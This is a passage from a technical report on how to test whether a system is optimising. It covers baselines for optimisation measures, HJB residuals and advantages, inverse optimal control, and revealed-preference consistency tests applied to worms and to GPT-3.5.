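Both definitions require a target that is small or improbable. But a capable optimiser will almost certainly bring the system to the target, so the target is no longer improbable. One response is to use two probability distributions, one for what happens with the optimiser and one for what would happen without it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel do this in their version of Yudkowsky's measure. They weight outcomes by a default distribution (the baseline, in this report's terms), which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

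The discussion below their essay includes the example of a room-tidying robot. Its owner believes that without the robot there is a 1 in 2,048 chance that the room will be tidy. The robot tidies it and scores 11 bits. Knowing in advance that the robot will succeed does not reduce the score, because the baseline is the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot. If the owner becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy, the score goes up.

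Some participants were uneasy that the amount of optimisation should depend on an observer's beliefs about something that never happened. One reply was to run a controlled experiment, recording what happens to the same messy room with and without the robot. This replaces the owner's beliefs with observed frequencies, as long as the tester can recreate the starting conditions and knows what to remove. Another participant argued that finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem.

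The ball in the bowl supports that complaint, because it has no robot to remove. Suppose we release a ball one metre to the side of the centre of a shallow parabolic bowl, and it comes to rest within a centimetre of the centre. We could choose any of these baselines:

| Baseline | Share of outcomes within a centimetre of the centre | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A random position up to a metre from the centre on either side | 1 per cent | 6.6 bits |
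| The same ball without friction, seen at a random moment | 0.64 per cent | 7.3 bits |
| Another ball with friction, left to settle | 100 per cent | 0 bits |

All of these baselines are valid. Comparing the ball with the frictionless baseline measures the effect of friction, while comparing it with the last one shows whether it does anything that other balls don't.

Even when there is an optimiser to remove, comparing outcomes with and without it can give the wrong answer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines himself playing Go and choosing each move to win. Unknown to him, a Go master stands behind him, ready to take over if he disappears or starts playing badly, so his side would be more likely to win without him. If the master would win 99 per cent of the time, Filan's win scores about 0.01 bits. If the baseline were instead a random player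 who wins one game in 1,000, the same win would score about 10 bits.

A commenter objected that if Filan's only goal were for his side to win, failing to let the master play would be a shortcoming. But Filan does not know that the master is there, and the commenter conceded that such mistakes are hard for this approach to handle. The tester could leave the master out of the baseline, but would first have to discover the master and decide that a backup should not count. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, at least against a weaker opponent. However, it gives that answer for the whole room, including the master, and the basin is so large partly because the master would step in.

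More recent work still takes the baseline as given. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses a system's passive dynamics to assign probabilities to whole trajectories. It measures how far an agent raises the probability of futures that are rare under those dynamics but valid under the constraints of the task. Someone must first fix the level of description, the baseline, what counts as valid and how finely to observe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats an initial distribution, which someone must also supply, as zero optimising power. As power increases, probability shifts towards better states. In an example with four states, the two best become more likely when power is 1, but only the best does when power is 10.

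### What attractors leave out

Even with an agreed baseline, many people would resist putting a ball settling in a bowl in the same category as a living mouse. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) excludes the ball by defining a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium, which roughly means that a flow of energy keeps the system from running down. The mouse meets this condition.

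Heylighen's condition may exclude too much. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) examines a pattern in Lenia, a simulated world in which some patterns move and recover from damage. The paper argues that Lenia meets many classic criteria for goal-directedness but has no obvious energy variable, so the condition excludes it. It suggests that the shape of a system's basin and similar properties might be enough to measure goal-directedness, but leaves the question open.

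Another objection is that attractors leave out learning. An agent can reach its goal in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Suppose one mouse has memorised the way to the cheese from every square of a maze, while another explores until it finds the cheese. Both reach the cheese from any square, so their basins of attraction look the same, even though only the explorer would also succeed in a new maze.

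Flint's definition can capture the difference if the observer treats the maze's layout as part of the state, because the explorer's basin then covers many mazes. But the definition does not give more weight to a change of maze than to a nudge within one. To detect learning, a tester has to specify the range of environments and make sure the system has not already been adapted to each of them.

### A trial in the Game of Life

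Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's ideas exact in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules don't include a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so Krakovna and Kumar represent both as patterns of cells and define an operation that places one inside the other.

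A pattern is robust for a set of target states, within a set of contexts, if the board reaches a target state whenever it starts with the pattern in one of those contexts. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. A system looks more like an optimiser as the set of contexts gets larger and the target set gets smaller.

Some well-known patterns correspond to Flint's examples. A block, a square of four live cells, resembles the bottle cap because it stays put but produces no more specific result. A glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, is like a satellite in orbit because it does not return to its course if something knocks it off. An eater absorbs gliders that approach it in the right way and is then alone on the board again. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to a ball in a valley because many starting boards lead to the same final one.

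The exact definitions revealed a problem that was not apparent in the informal version. Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty board as an optimising system, because small clumps of cells that cannot survive die out and leave it empty again. They later realised that any finite pattern passes the same test if the clumps are far enough away, and they withdrew the example. The distant cells work like the dummy coordinate, since they return to zero whatever the pattern does. A useful set of contexts therefore has to include disturbances that interact with the pattern.

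Such disturbances usually destroy the pattern. A commenter who knew the game well noted that a block repairs itself after losing any one of its cells, but does not withstand single live cells placed next to it. Almost any larger pattern typically disintegrates when changed. The trial therefore provides precise definitions but few robust patterns to test them on. It also leaves size undefined. Krakovna and Kumar consider counting the states in a set, counting live cells and measuring the length of the shortest program that describes the set, but none of these is clearly the right choice.

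### Outcomes and single moments

Suppose a mouse wanders around a maze for 88 moves, then walks straight to the cheese in 12. Another mouse searches for the cheese throughout and also finds it on move 100. If the objective is only to reach the cheese by move 100, both mice get the same score in bits, because the calculation uses only the final outcome and the baseline. The score does not show that the first mouse changed its behaviour after move 88.

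Flint's definition does not locate the change either. If a system is certain to reach the target, it is in the basin at every moment before then, whatever it is doing. Krakovna and Kumar's definition requires only that the board reach the target at some step, so a mouse that ran over the cheese and kept going would satisfy it. They also describe a stricter condition, that the system must eventually stay in the target, but this concerns what happens after arrival. *Defining optimization* suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory. If so, a tester needs a way to find when it starts and stops.

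A system's score can fall even while it makes the best available moves, so scoring each state along the way and measuring how fast the score rises is an unreliable test of whether the system is optimising at a given time. Dovetail calls the amount of optimisation per unit of time "optimization power". Suppose a mouse is in a maze of 1,024 squares, with the cheese just behind a long wall. Only 32 squares are at least as close to the cheese in a straight line as the mouse's square, so its position scores 5 bits. To get around the wall, the mouse has to walk away from the cheese. After ten moves, each the best available, 128 squares are at least as close and the score has fallen to 3 bits, a rate of −0.2 bits per move.

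Ranking the squares by walking distance to the cheese would fix this, since every correct move would then take the mouse to a better square. But the tester would first have to work out the shortest route from every square, which means solving the mouse's optimisation problem.

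## Checking a path against the conditions for an optimum

An optimal path must satisfy certain conditions at every moment, so a tester can check a path as it unfolds instead of judging only its endpoint. The simplest check is whether the system is moving in the direction that lowers the objective fastest.

### The direction of steepest descent

Suppose the objective is a function *f* of the state. Its gradient, ∇*f*, points in the direction in which *f* rises fastest, so −∇*f* points in the direction of steepest descent. The tester computes the cosine of the angle between −∇*f* and the system's velocity. The cosine is 1 if the system is going straight down the steepest slope, 0 if it is moving along a contour and −1 if it is going straight up.

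Let *f* = *x*² + 10*y*², which is lowest at the origin, and put the system at the point (1, 1). The gradient there is (2, 20), so steepest descent runs almost parallel to the *y*-axis. A system that heads straight for the minimum moves in the direction (−1, −1), and its cosine is

22 / (√404 × √2) = 0.77.

A system that always follows steepest descent gets the maximum score of 1, but it travels along the curve *y* = *x*¹⁰, which drops almost to the *x*-axis, and then moves slowly along the axis towards the origin. The direct route is better. Newton's method, a standard algorithm that uses the curvature of *f* as well as its slope, takes this route in one step. It divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction (2 and 20 here), which gives the step (−1, −1) and reaches the minimum exactly.

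The score also depends on the units. If we replace *y* with *z* = √10 *y*, the objective becomes *x*² + *z*² and its contours become circles. The direct route now scores 1, and the system that scored 1 before scores 0.96. Only the sign of the cosine is unaffected by such changes, because a positive sign means that *f* is falling, which does not depend on the units.

Steepest descent means the largest fall in *f* for a step of a given length, so it depends on the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles at each point. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012) proves that if a system's motion strictly lowers some smooth function everywhere except at resting points, then a metric can be chosen, away from those points, that makes the motion exactly steepest descent on that function.

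Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* extends the theorem to a wider class of equations using the same construction. Steepest descent always runs at right angles to the contours, so the construction defines "right angles" so that the system's actual direction of motion meets this condition. It then sets the unit of length in that direction to make the slope match the speed. Lengths along the contours can be chosen freely, so there are many such metrics.

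The energy of the damped ball from the earlier section does not meet the theorem's condition, because the energy stops decreasing for an instant whenever the ball turns round. But the other function given there, 1.5*x*² + *xv* + *v*², decreases at every moment until the ball is at rest, so in some metric the ball is performing steepest descent on it. Bárta proves that no such metric extends to a resting point that paths spiral into, as the ball's do. This makes little difference to a tester, because the metric is still defined at every point on the ball's path before it comes to rest.

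Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, apply the same idea to the rules by which brains and neural networks learn. They also work out how distorted the metric has to be. For a step at an angle ψ to steepest descent, the least distorted metric that makes it steepest descent has a condition number of

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|).

The condition number is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which the metric rescales squared lengths. It is 1 for a step along the gradient and about 4.5 for the direct route from (1, 1), and it grows without limit as the step turns towards the contour. Shoji and colleagues suggest that its inverse could measure how similar a step is to steepest descent. But the condition number is computed from the ordinary angle, so changing the units alters it too.

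They also cover learning with temporary setbacks by replacing the loss with its average over an upcoming period. This average falls steadily, but using it changes the objective, because it depends on the system's upcoming states as well as its current one.

A tester who uses the cosine to measure the degree of optimisation must therefore choose the metric in advance. A natural choice is the energy the system uses to move in each direction, which makes the metric one of the problem's constraints. Even then, the cosine is highest in the direction of the fastest immediate fall, so the mouse that walks away from the cheese to get round a wall would score negatively on every correct step of the detour.

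### The cost of each moment

To give credit for a detour, the test has to take account of what the detour makes possible later. Suppose the state *x* changes at a rate *F*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the system's action, and the system pays costs at a rate *ℓ*(*x*, *u*). Let *V*(*x*) be the lowest total cost that any sequence of actions could achieve starting from *x*. Now let the system take some action *u* for a short time d*t* and act perfectly afterwards. Its total cost cannot be lower than the best possible, so

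*ℓ*(*x*, *u*) d*t* + *V*(*x* + *F*(*x*, *u*) d*t*) ≥ *V*(*x*).

Over a short time, *V* changes by approximately ∇*V* · *F* d*t*. Subtracting *V*(*x*) from both sides and dividing by d*t* gives

*r*(*x*, *u*) = *ℓ*(*x*, *u*) + ∇*V*(*x*) · *F*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0.

The quantity *r*, called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) residual, measures how fast the system is adding unnecessary cost. It is zero if the action is the best available and positive otherwise. The HJB equation sets the smallest possible value of *r* in each state to zero.

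The residuals along a path add up to something useful. Since ∇*V* · *F* is the rate at which *V* changes as the system moves, integrating *r* over the window gives

total residual = cost paid + *V*(end) − *V*(start).

The right-hand side is the cost the system has accumulated, plus the minimum remaining cost, minus the minimum total cost from the start. This is the excess cost that the system's choices have caused so far.

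Take a system whose state runs away from zero unless a control pushes it back:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, with cost ∫ (3*x*² + *u*²) d*t*, starting at *x* = 1.

The objective penalises both distance from zero and control effort. We try *V* = *px*². The residual is then 3*x*² + *u*² + 2*px*(*x* + *u*). It is smallest when *u* = −*px*, where it equals (3 + 2*p* − *p*²)*x*². This is zero when *p* is 3 or −1, and −1 is impossible because the cost cannot be negative. So *V* = 3*x*², the optimal control is *u* = −3*x*, and the lowest possible cost from *x* = 1 is 3.

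Suppose the tester observes *u* = −2*x* instead. With *V* = 3*x*², the residual simplifies to (*u* + 3*x*)², the squared distance between the observed action and the best one. For this control, the residual equals *x*². The state shrinks as *e*^(−*t*), so the residual integrates to 0.5. Adding up the costs directly gives 3.5, which is 0.5 more than the optimum.

Half of the excess builds up in the first 0.35 units of time. The residual shrinks in proportion to *x*², so its decline does not mean that the controller improves. Dividing the residual by *V* gives one third throughout. One can also compare the action with a baseline at the same moment. Doing nothing has a residual of 9*x*², and the observed control avoids eight ninths of it. This baseline would not work for the rescaled score from the first section, because a system that never acts moves ever further from zero and its cost is infinite.

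The window is part of the problem too. If the cost stops counting at a fixed time, the optimal control is *u* = −*kx* with a gain *k* that depends on the time left, τ:

*k* = 3(*e*^(4τ) − 1) / (*e*^(4τ) + 3).

The optimal gain is close to 3 when plenty of time remains and falls to zero at the end, when a correction takes effort but has no time to bring any benefit. A constant gain of 2 is too low at first, right when 0.55 units of time remain, and too high after that.

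In most problems *V* is much harder to find. *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) uses a relaxed form of the HJB condition, which can certify that a path is optimal without the exact *V*. If a smooth function *v* is zero at the target and *ℓ* + ∇*v* · *F* is never negative, then *v* never exceeds *V*. For a path that ends at the target, the total residual computed with *v* is therefore at least as large as the true excess, so a small total proves that the path is nearly optimal. A large total may only mean that the tester picked a poor *v*. In the example, *v* = 2*x*² meets these conditions, and its residual along the observed path is 3*x*², which integrates to 1.5, so the excess cannot be more than 1.5.

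This check requires the tester to specify which variables are actions and what alternatives the system had. A system with no alternatives, such as a rock, would have a residual of zero under every objective.

### The same test for separate moves

In a Markov decision process, the corresponding quantity is the advantage. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected total reward from state *s* if the system acts optimally, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total if it takes action *a* first and acts optimally afterwards. The advantage is

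*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. (Researchers often define the advantage relative to a system's current policy, in which case it can be positive. The version here is relative to the optimal policy.)

Each advantage equals the expected reward for the move, plus γ times the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. When we discount the advantages and add them up along a path, the values of the intermediate states cancel on average, so the expected sum is the system's expected reward minus the best possible expected reward. Because each advantage uses expected values instead of the actual outcome, the test does not penalise bad luck. A mouse that makes the right move but slips on a wet floor still scores zero for that move.

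In a maze where each move has a reward of −1 until the mouse reaches the cheese, a step closer to the cheese has an advantage of 0, bumping into a wall has −1, and a step away has −2, because the mouse needs another move to undo it. The previous section described a mouse that wandered for 88 moves and then walked straight to the cheese in 12. If it started 20 steps from the cheese, its advantages add up to −80, and all of this loss comes from the first 88 moves. The advantages can therefore show when the mouse's behaviour changed, at least for this one objective, while the outcome score could not. Dividing a path among several objectives requires further methods.

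The result depends on the objective, however. If the mouse only has to reach the cheese by move 100, each of its moves has a loss of zero, because it could still get there in time afterwards. Early on, any other move would also have had a loss of zero, so these zeros are no evidence of whether the mouse was trying to reach the cheese. With 12 moves left and 12 steps to go, any wrong move would have made the mouse miss the deadline, so a zero is much stronger evidence that it was trying. A tester should therefore report the losses of the alternative moves alongside those of the moves the system made.

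Advantages also give more detail than the share of optimal moves, which Arghal and colleagues used for their language model. That share counts every wrong move equally, although a wrong turn in an open room may add two moves and a fall into a pit may end the run. But advantages are calculated assuming perfect play afterwards, so a clumsy mouse scores worse for avoiding a narrow ledge, even if avoiding it is sensible given its limited ability.

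### Kalman's question

So far the tester has specified the cost completely. A weaker claim is that a system is optimal for some cost of a particular kind. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints on it and, in some simple cases, found the criteria that would lead to that policy. A year later, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control law, one that makes the action proportional to the state, is optimal for some quadratic cost.

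For the system above, a linear law is *u* = −*kx*, and the state returns to zero whenever the gain *k* is greater than 1. Let the cost be *qx*² + *u*², where *q* is the weight on the state. Repeating the calculation with *q* in place of 3 shows that a gain of *k* is optimal when

*q* = *k*² − 2*k*.

This table compares three gains, with the state starting at 1:

| Gain | Total *x*² | Total *u*² | State weight *q* for which the gain is optimal |
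|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

A gain of 1.5 stabilises the system, but it is optimal only if the cost has a negative state weight, which rewards the system for being away from zero. The table shows that a gain of 1.5 leaves the state further from zero than a gain of 2 and also uses more control effort. The total effort is greater because the weaker control lets the deviation last longer.

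The observed control from the worked example, with a gain of 2, is optimal when the state weight is zero and the control must bring the state back to zero. Without that requirement, doing nothing would be optimal because it uses no effort. The same behaviour therefore has an excess cost of 0.5 under the cost function the tester named, but none under a cost function that counts only effort, provided the state must return to zero.

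Under Kalman's condition for systems with a single input, the feedback must not amplify a disturbance to the input at any frequency. In this example the critical disturbance is a steady push. With a gain of 3, the control more than cancels the push, leaving a net input half as large in the opposite direction. With a gain of 2, the net input is as large as the push, and with a gain of 1.5 it is twice as large, which violates the condition. A tester who can push the system could therefore detect this failure without computing *V*.

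*Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the modern version for systems with many variables. If the tester names the cost, solving the Riccati equation gives the optimal gains, which the tester compares with the observed ones. If the tester does not name the cost, a computer can search for cost weights and a value function that together satisfy the optimality conditions. For a fixed control law these conditions are linear, so the search is a convex problem that standard software can solve. If there is no solution, the law is not optimal for any cost of this kind.

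The test can fail this definitely only because the family of costs is limited. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) shows that every linear law of this type is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include a product of state and control. For a gain of 1.5, one such cost is (*u* + 1.5*x*)². It is zero when *u* = −1.5*x* and positive otherwise, so it is a smooth version of the move-matching reward.

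A pass is also less specific than a failure, because the same behaviour can be optimal for more than one cost. Palan and colleagues point out that a linear law usually does not determine its quadratic cost, even up to an overall scale factor. In the example with one state and one control, each gain corresponds to a single ratio of weights, but with more variables, several quite different costs can lead to the same law.

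### Noisy and partial records

Real records rarely satisfy any optimality condition exactly, so Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, measure how far each condition is from holding. They use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best point under constraints. Roughly, at that point, any small change that would improve the objective must violate a constraint.

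Suppose a heater with a maximum power of 1 kilowatt brings a room to 15 + 4*u* degrees when it runs at *u* kilowatts, and the objective is to minimise the squared difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. At full power the room reaches only 19 degrees. The slope of the objective is −8, so more power would reduce it, but the heater is at its limit. The KKT conditions account for this by adding a multiplier for the limit, here 8, which cancels the slope and leaves a residual of zero. At 0.75 kilowatts, the room reaches 18 degrees and the slope is −16. The heater is below its limit, so the multiplier has to be zero and the whole slope remains as a residual.

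This residual is a slope, not an amount of excess cost. Measuring power in watts would divide it by a thousand, but the heater's excess cost would still be 3 (a squared distance of 4 instead of 1). Keshavarz and colleagues also have to choose how to weight violations of different conditions. They use the method mainly to find an unknown objective, by choosing the one that minimises the residuals. If the objective is fixed, only the multipliers are left to choose, and the same calculation becomes a test. Keshavarz and colleagues conclude that many large residuals mean the model of an optimising process cannot fit the data well.

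Residuals can be small even when the objective is wrong. In one simulation, Keshavarz and colleagues generated 200 purchasing decisions over five products from a utility function based on square roots, then fitted a quadratic utility function to them. The fitted function had the wrong form, but it predicted demand at new prices with an error of only 6 per cent.

In a second simulation, the cost at each step was known, and the researchers fitted a value function to 100 steps of a complex controller's behaviour. A simpler controller using the fitted function performed almost as well, with an average cost of 173.4 against 173.0. The method worked for copying a controller, but a tester who fits the value function to the behaviour may pass a system that is not optimal. In the worked example, the observed control *u* = −2*x* minimises the immediate cost plus the rate of change of 2*x*² at every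 moment, so it appears optimal if the tester uses 2*x*² as the value function. But the true value function is 3*x*², and the control's cost is 0.5 above the minimum. The tester therefore has to check both that the value function solves the HJB equation for the stated cost and that the actions fit the value function.

Other methods don't use the value function. *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl) measures how far a path violates first-order conditions. Any optimal path must satisfy these conditions, but some other paths do too. In the example, the condition is that the acceleration d²*x*/d*t*² equals 4*x*. The optimal path, *e*^(−2*t*), satisfies it, and the observed path, *e*^(−*t*), does not.

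However, *e*^(2*t*) also satisfies the condition. It is the path of a system with *u* = *x*, which pushes itself away from zero at ever greater cost. The condition compares a path only with others that start and end at the same points, and if the system has to end the window far from zero, this path has the lowest cost. The principle of stationary action has the same weakness. A tester therefore has to add a condition on how the path ends.

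Noise affects these tests differently. If a tester estimates the acceleration from readings of *x* taken 0.01 time units apart, each with a typical error of 0.001, the estimate has a typical error of about 24, while the true value is never more than 1. The tester would have to smooth the data first. The HJB residual can be computed without the acceleration if the control is recorded, but it is a square, so errors increase it on average. A typical error of 0.1 in the recorded control adds 0.01 per unit of time, or 0.5 over 50 units, so a perfect controller would appear to have the same excess as the one with a gain of 2. A tester who knows the size of the errors can subtract their average effect.

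Assuming that a system is optimal can help when fitting a control law to noisy data. In simulations with few demonstrations, Palan and colleagues found that laws required to be optimal for some quadratic cost always had a finite running cost, while laws fitted without this requirement sometimes had an infinite one. But *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) warns that the requirement can introduce bias if the demonstrator is not optimal. A tester who imposed it would also be assuming what the test is meant to determine.

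Later work on inverse optimal control has relaxed some of the data requirements. Zhang and Ringh (2024), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear–quadratic systems*, study estimates that converge on the true cost as data accumulate. Pauwels and colleagues describe paths by how much time they spend at each combination of state and action, so they can pool many paths and bound the sampling error. According to Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, earlier studies mainly recovered the cost of the state and took the cost of control as given. They reconstruct both, and the cost of the final state, but from inputs they assume are optimal.

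These methods generally rely on a model of how the system responds to its actions, and an error in the model can reverse the test's result. If the tester believed that the state in the worked example grew without control at a rate of 0.25*x* instead of *x*, the optimal gain for the same cost would be 2, and the observed control would seem optimal. If the controller used this mistaken model instead, its actions would be optimal under that model, but a test based on the true dynamics would still assign it a penalty of 0.5.

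A missing variable can distort the result just as much. Suppose a door in the maze is shut but the tester's map shows it open. A mouse that goes the long way round will seem to lose two moves with every step away from the door, although it is taking the shortest available path.

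## Testing choices for consistency

The conditions in the previous section require a model of how a system responds to its actions. Economists have developed a test that requires only a record of what someone chose and what else they could have afforded. The test checks whether any utility function of a reasonable kind could account for all the choices together, so it does not require a stated objective.

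### Purchases that contradict each other

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when a second would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. The preference is strict if the second would have cost less, since the shopper could have bought it and had money left for a little more of everything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this approach to work by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938.

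The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out certain cycles in a shopper's choices. If their purchases reveal a preference for bundle A over B, for B over C, and so on down to some last bundle, then no purchase may reveal a strict preference for the last bundle over A.

Two purchases are enough to violate the consistency condition. When apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, a shopper buys one apple and two oranges for 5, although two apples and one orange would have cost 4. Later, when apples cost 2 and oranges cost 1, the shopper buys two apples and one orange for 5, although one apple and two oranges would have cost 4. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for one apple and two oranges over two apples and one orange, and the second reveals the opposite preference.

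If the shopper had bought these bundles the other way round, there would be no contradiction. Each purchase would have cost 4, and the alternative would have cost 5. A shopper with only 4 to spend could not have afforded the alternative, so neither purchase would reveal a preference between the two.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that these cycles are the only obstacle to explaining a shopper's purchases as utility maximisation. His theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises it. "Rationalises" means that each purchase had at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could afford. "Strictly increasing" means that more of any good is always better, which excludes the constant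 function that would fit any behaviour.

A computer can check this by looking for a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ (the value of extra money) for each purchase *t*, such that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*).

For the contradictory shopper, both differences in cost are 4 − 5 = −1. The inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive. When a solution exists, its values can be used to construct a utility function that fits the purchases. Because this function is fitted after the fact, passing the test shows only that the choices are compatible with some objective.

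### A degree of consistency

Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how badly a set of choices fails the consistency test. The tester picks a fraction *e* and counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that would have cost at most *e* times what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the highest *e* up to which the choices contain no contradiction.

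In the example, the shopper spent 5 each time and the alternative cost 4. With *e* at 0.9, the threshold is 4.5, so both preferences are still strict. With *e* at 0.8, the threshold is exactly 4, so neither is strict and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. Some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as every bundle costing up to 80 per cent of the budget, although it may rank a bundle costing between 80 and 100 per cent above the purchase.

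*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes another measure, which is how much money a trader could extract from the chooser. A trader could buy each of the two bundles for 4 at the prices where the shopper passed it over, then sell it to the shopper for 5 at the prices where the shopper chose it. The trader would make 2 on sales of 10, or 20 per cent.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that the CCEI can also miss a violation. Suppose apples and oranges both cost 1, and a shopper buys one of each when two apples would have cost the same. Later, with apples at 2 and oranges at 1, the shopper buys two apples for 4 when one of each would have cost 3. This violates GARP, but lowering *e* even slightly below 1 removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is still 1.

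### When the tester names the utility function

In the matching problem, the tester already has an objective and can score each purchase separately by comparing its value with the highest value the same money could have bought. The table shows these scores for the contradictory shopper under three objectives, assuming the shop will sell part of a fruit.

| Objective | Prices (apple, orange) | Value reached | Best value for 5 | Value forgone | Lowest cost of the value reached |
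|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples × oranges | 1, 2 | 2 | 3.125 | 1.125 | 4 |
| Apples × oranges | 2, 1 | 2 | 3.125 | 1.125 | 4 |
| Apples + oranges | 1, 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Apples + oranges | 2, 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Apples only | 1, 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Apples only | 2, 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

These scores can show when a chooser did badly, which the CCEI cannot do because it is one number for the whole record. A shopper who wanted only apples did much worse in the first purchase than in the second.

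The value forgone depends on the scale of the utility function, but the last column is in money. Dividing it by the 5 spent gives an efficiency of 0.8 for the first objective, which equals the CCEI. For any continuous, strictly increasing utility function, the lowest efficiency on any purchase is at most the CCEI, because a function with an efficiency above the CCEI on every purchase would rationalise the choices at a higher *e*.

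A low CCEI counts against every objective of this kind, but a high one does not support any particular objective. The consistent shopper spent 4 each time and has a CCEI of 1. If the objective is apples times oranges, this shopper wasted nothing. If the objective is the total number of fruits, the shopper wasted a quarter of the budget, because the same number of fruits (three) could have been bought for 3.

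A tester can also restrict the family of objectives without naming a specific objective. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of someone who bets on one of two equally likely events. A ticket paying 1 on the first event costs 2, and a ticket paying 1 on the second costs 1. The bettor buys one of the more expensive tickets. A single purchase cannot violate GARP, but the same money would have bought two of the cheaper tickets, which together pay twice as much with the same probability. The purchase therefore fails the test if the tester requires the utility function to prefer better odds of winning more money.

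### How often random choosers pass

Passing a consistency test is informative only if a chooser without an objective would probably have failed it. The test's power is its ability to catch such choosers, and testers usually estimate it by simulating choosers who pick at random from each budget.

The two-purchase example has very little power. With 5 to spend at each set of prices, the two budget lines cross a third of the way along each. Random choices violate GARP only if each lands in the third of its line that would have cost less than 5 at the other prices. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so a random chooser passes 89 per cent of the time. If the budget lines never cross, no pair of choices can violate GARP.

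Adding budgets helps, but experiments with only two goods cannot reveal a chooser who is consistent between any two bundles yet chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. With two goods, every such cycle includes a pair of choices that directly contradict each other.

### Worms choosing between bacteria

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) applied the test to an animal with 302 neurons. They held each worm in a small chip at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying bacteria on which worms grow quickly and the other bacteria of medium quality. The worm could swing its head between the streams while electrodes recorded each swallow.

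The experiment treated swallows as money, since a swallow used in one stream could not be used in the other. Doubling the density of bacteria halved the price of the food, meaning the number of swallows needed to eat a given amount. The researchers used seven combinations of densities. Each worm faced only one, for 12 minutes, because a longer meal might have changed its preferences. They tested 203 worms, about half of which had spent the previous day with both foods.

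The average choices in both groups satisfied GARP. Katzen and colleagues then simulated 100 million sets of averages with the measured sampling error and found no violations. However, worms choosing at random would have satisfied GARP on these seven budgets 87 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of consistency.

For a more demanding test, the researchers fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict what they would choose on 11 budgets from earlier experiments with people. Random choices pass the test on those budgets only 6 per cent of the time, while the predicted choices passed at least 98 per cent of the time. But no worm faced the 11 budgets. The result also concerns averages over many worms, each of which made only one choice and so could not have contradicted itself.

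Katzen and colleagues could also test particular objectives. A worm maximising the total amount eaten would have fed only in the denser stream, and a worm maximising high-quality food would have eaten only that food. A worm maximising growth would have behaved much like one maximising the total, because worms grow at similar rates on the two foods (0.50 and 0.43 per day). The worms ate some of both, which counts against all three objectives. The researchers acknowledge that a worm may be unable to stop its head in mid-swing, in which case the mixed diet would partly reflect a physical constraint.

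### Budget tests of language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each run, the model completed 25 tasks, dividing 100 points between two goods whose prices varied from task to task. Each pair of goods was two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers did 100 runs with each pair and gave the same tasks to people.

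Between 81 and 95 of each 100 runs contained no violation of GARP, and the average CCEI was at least 0.997 for every pair of goods. For people, the average ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. The test had high power, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

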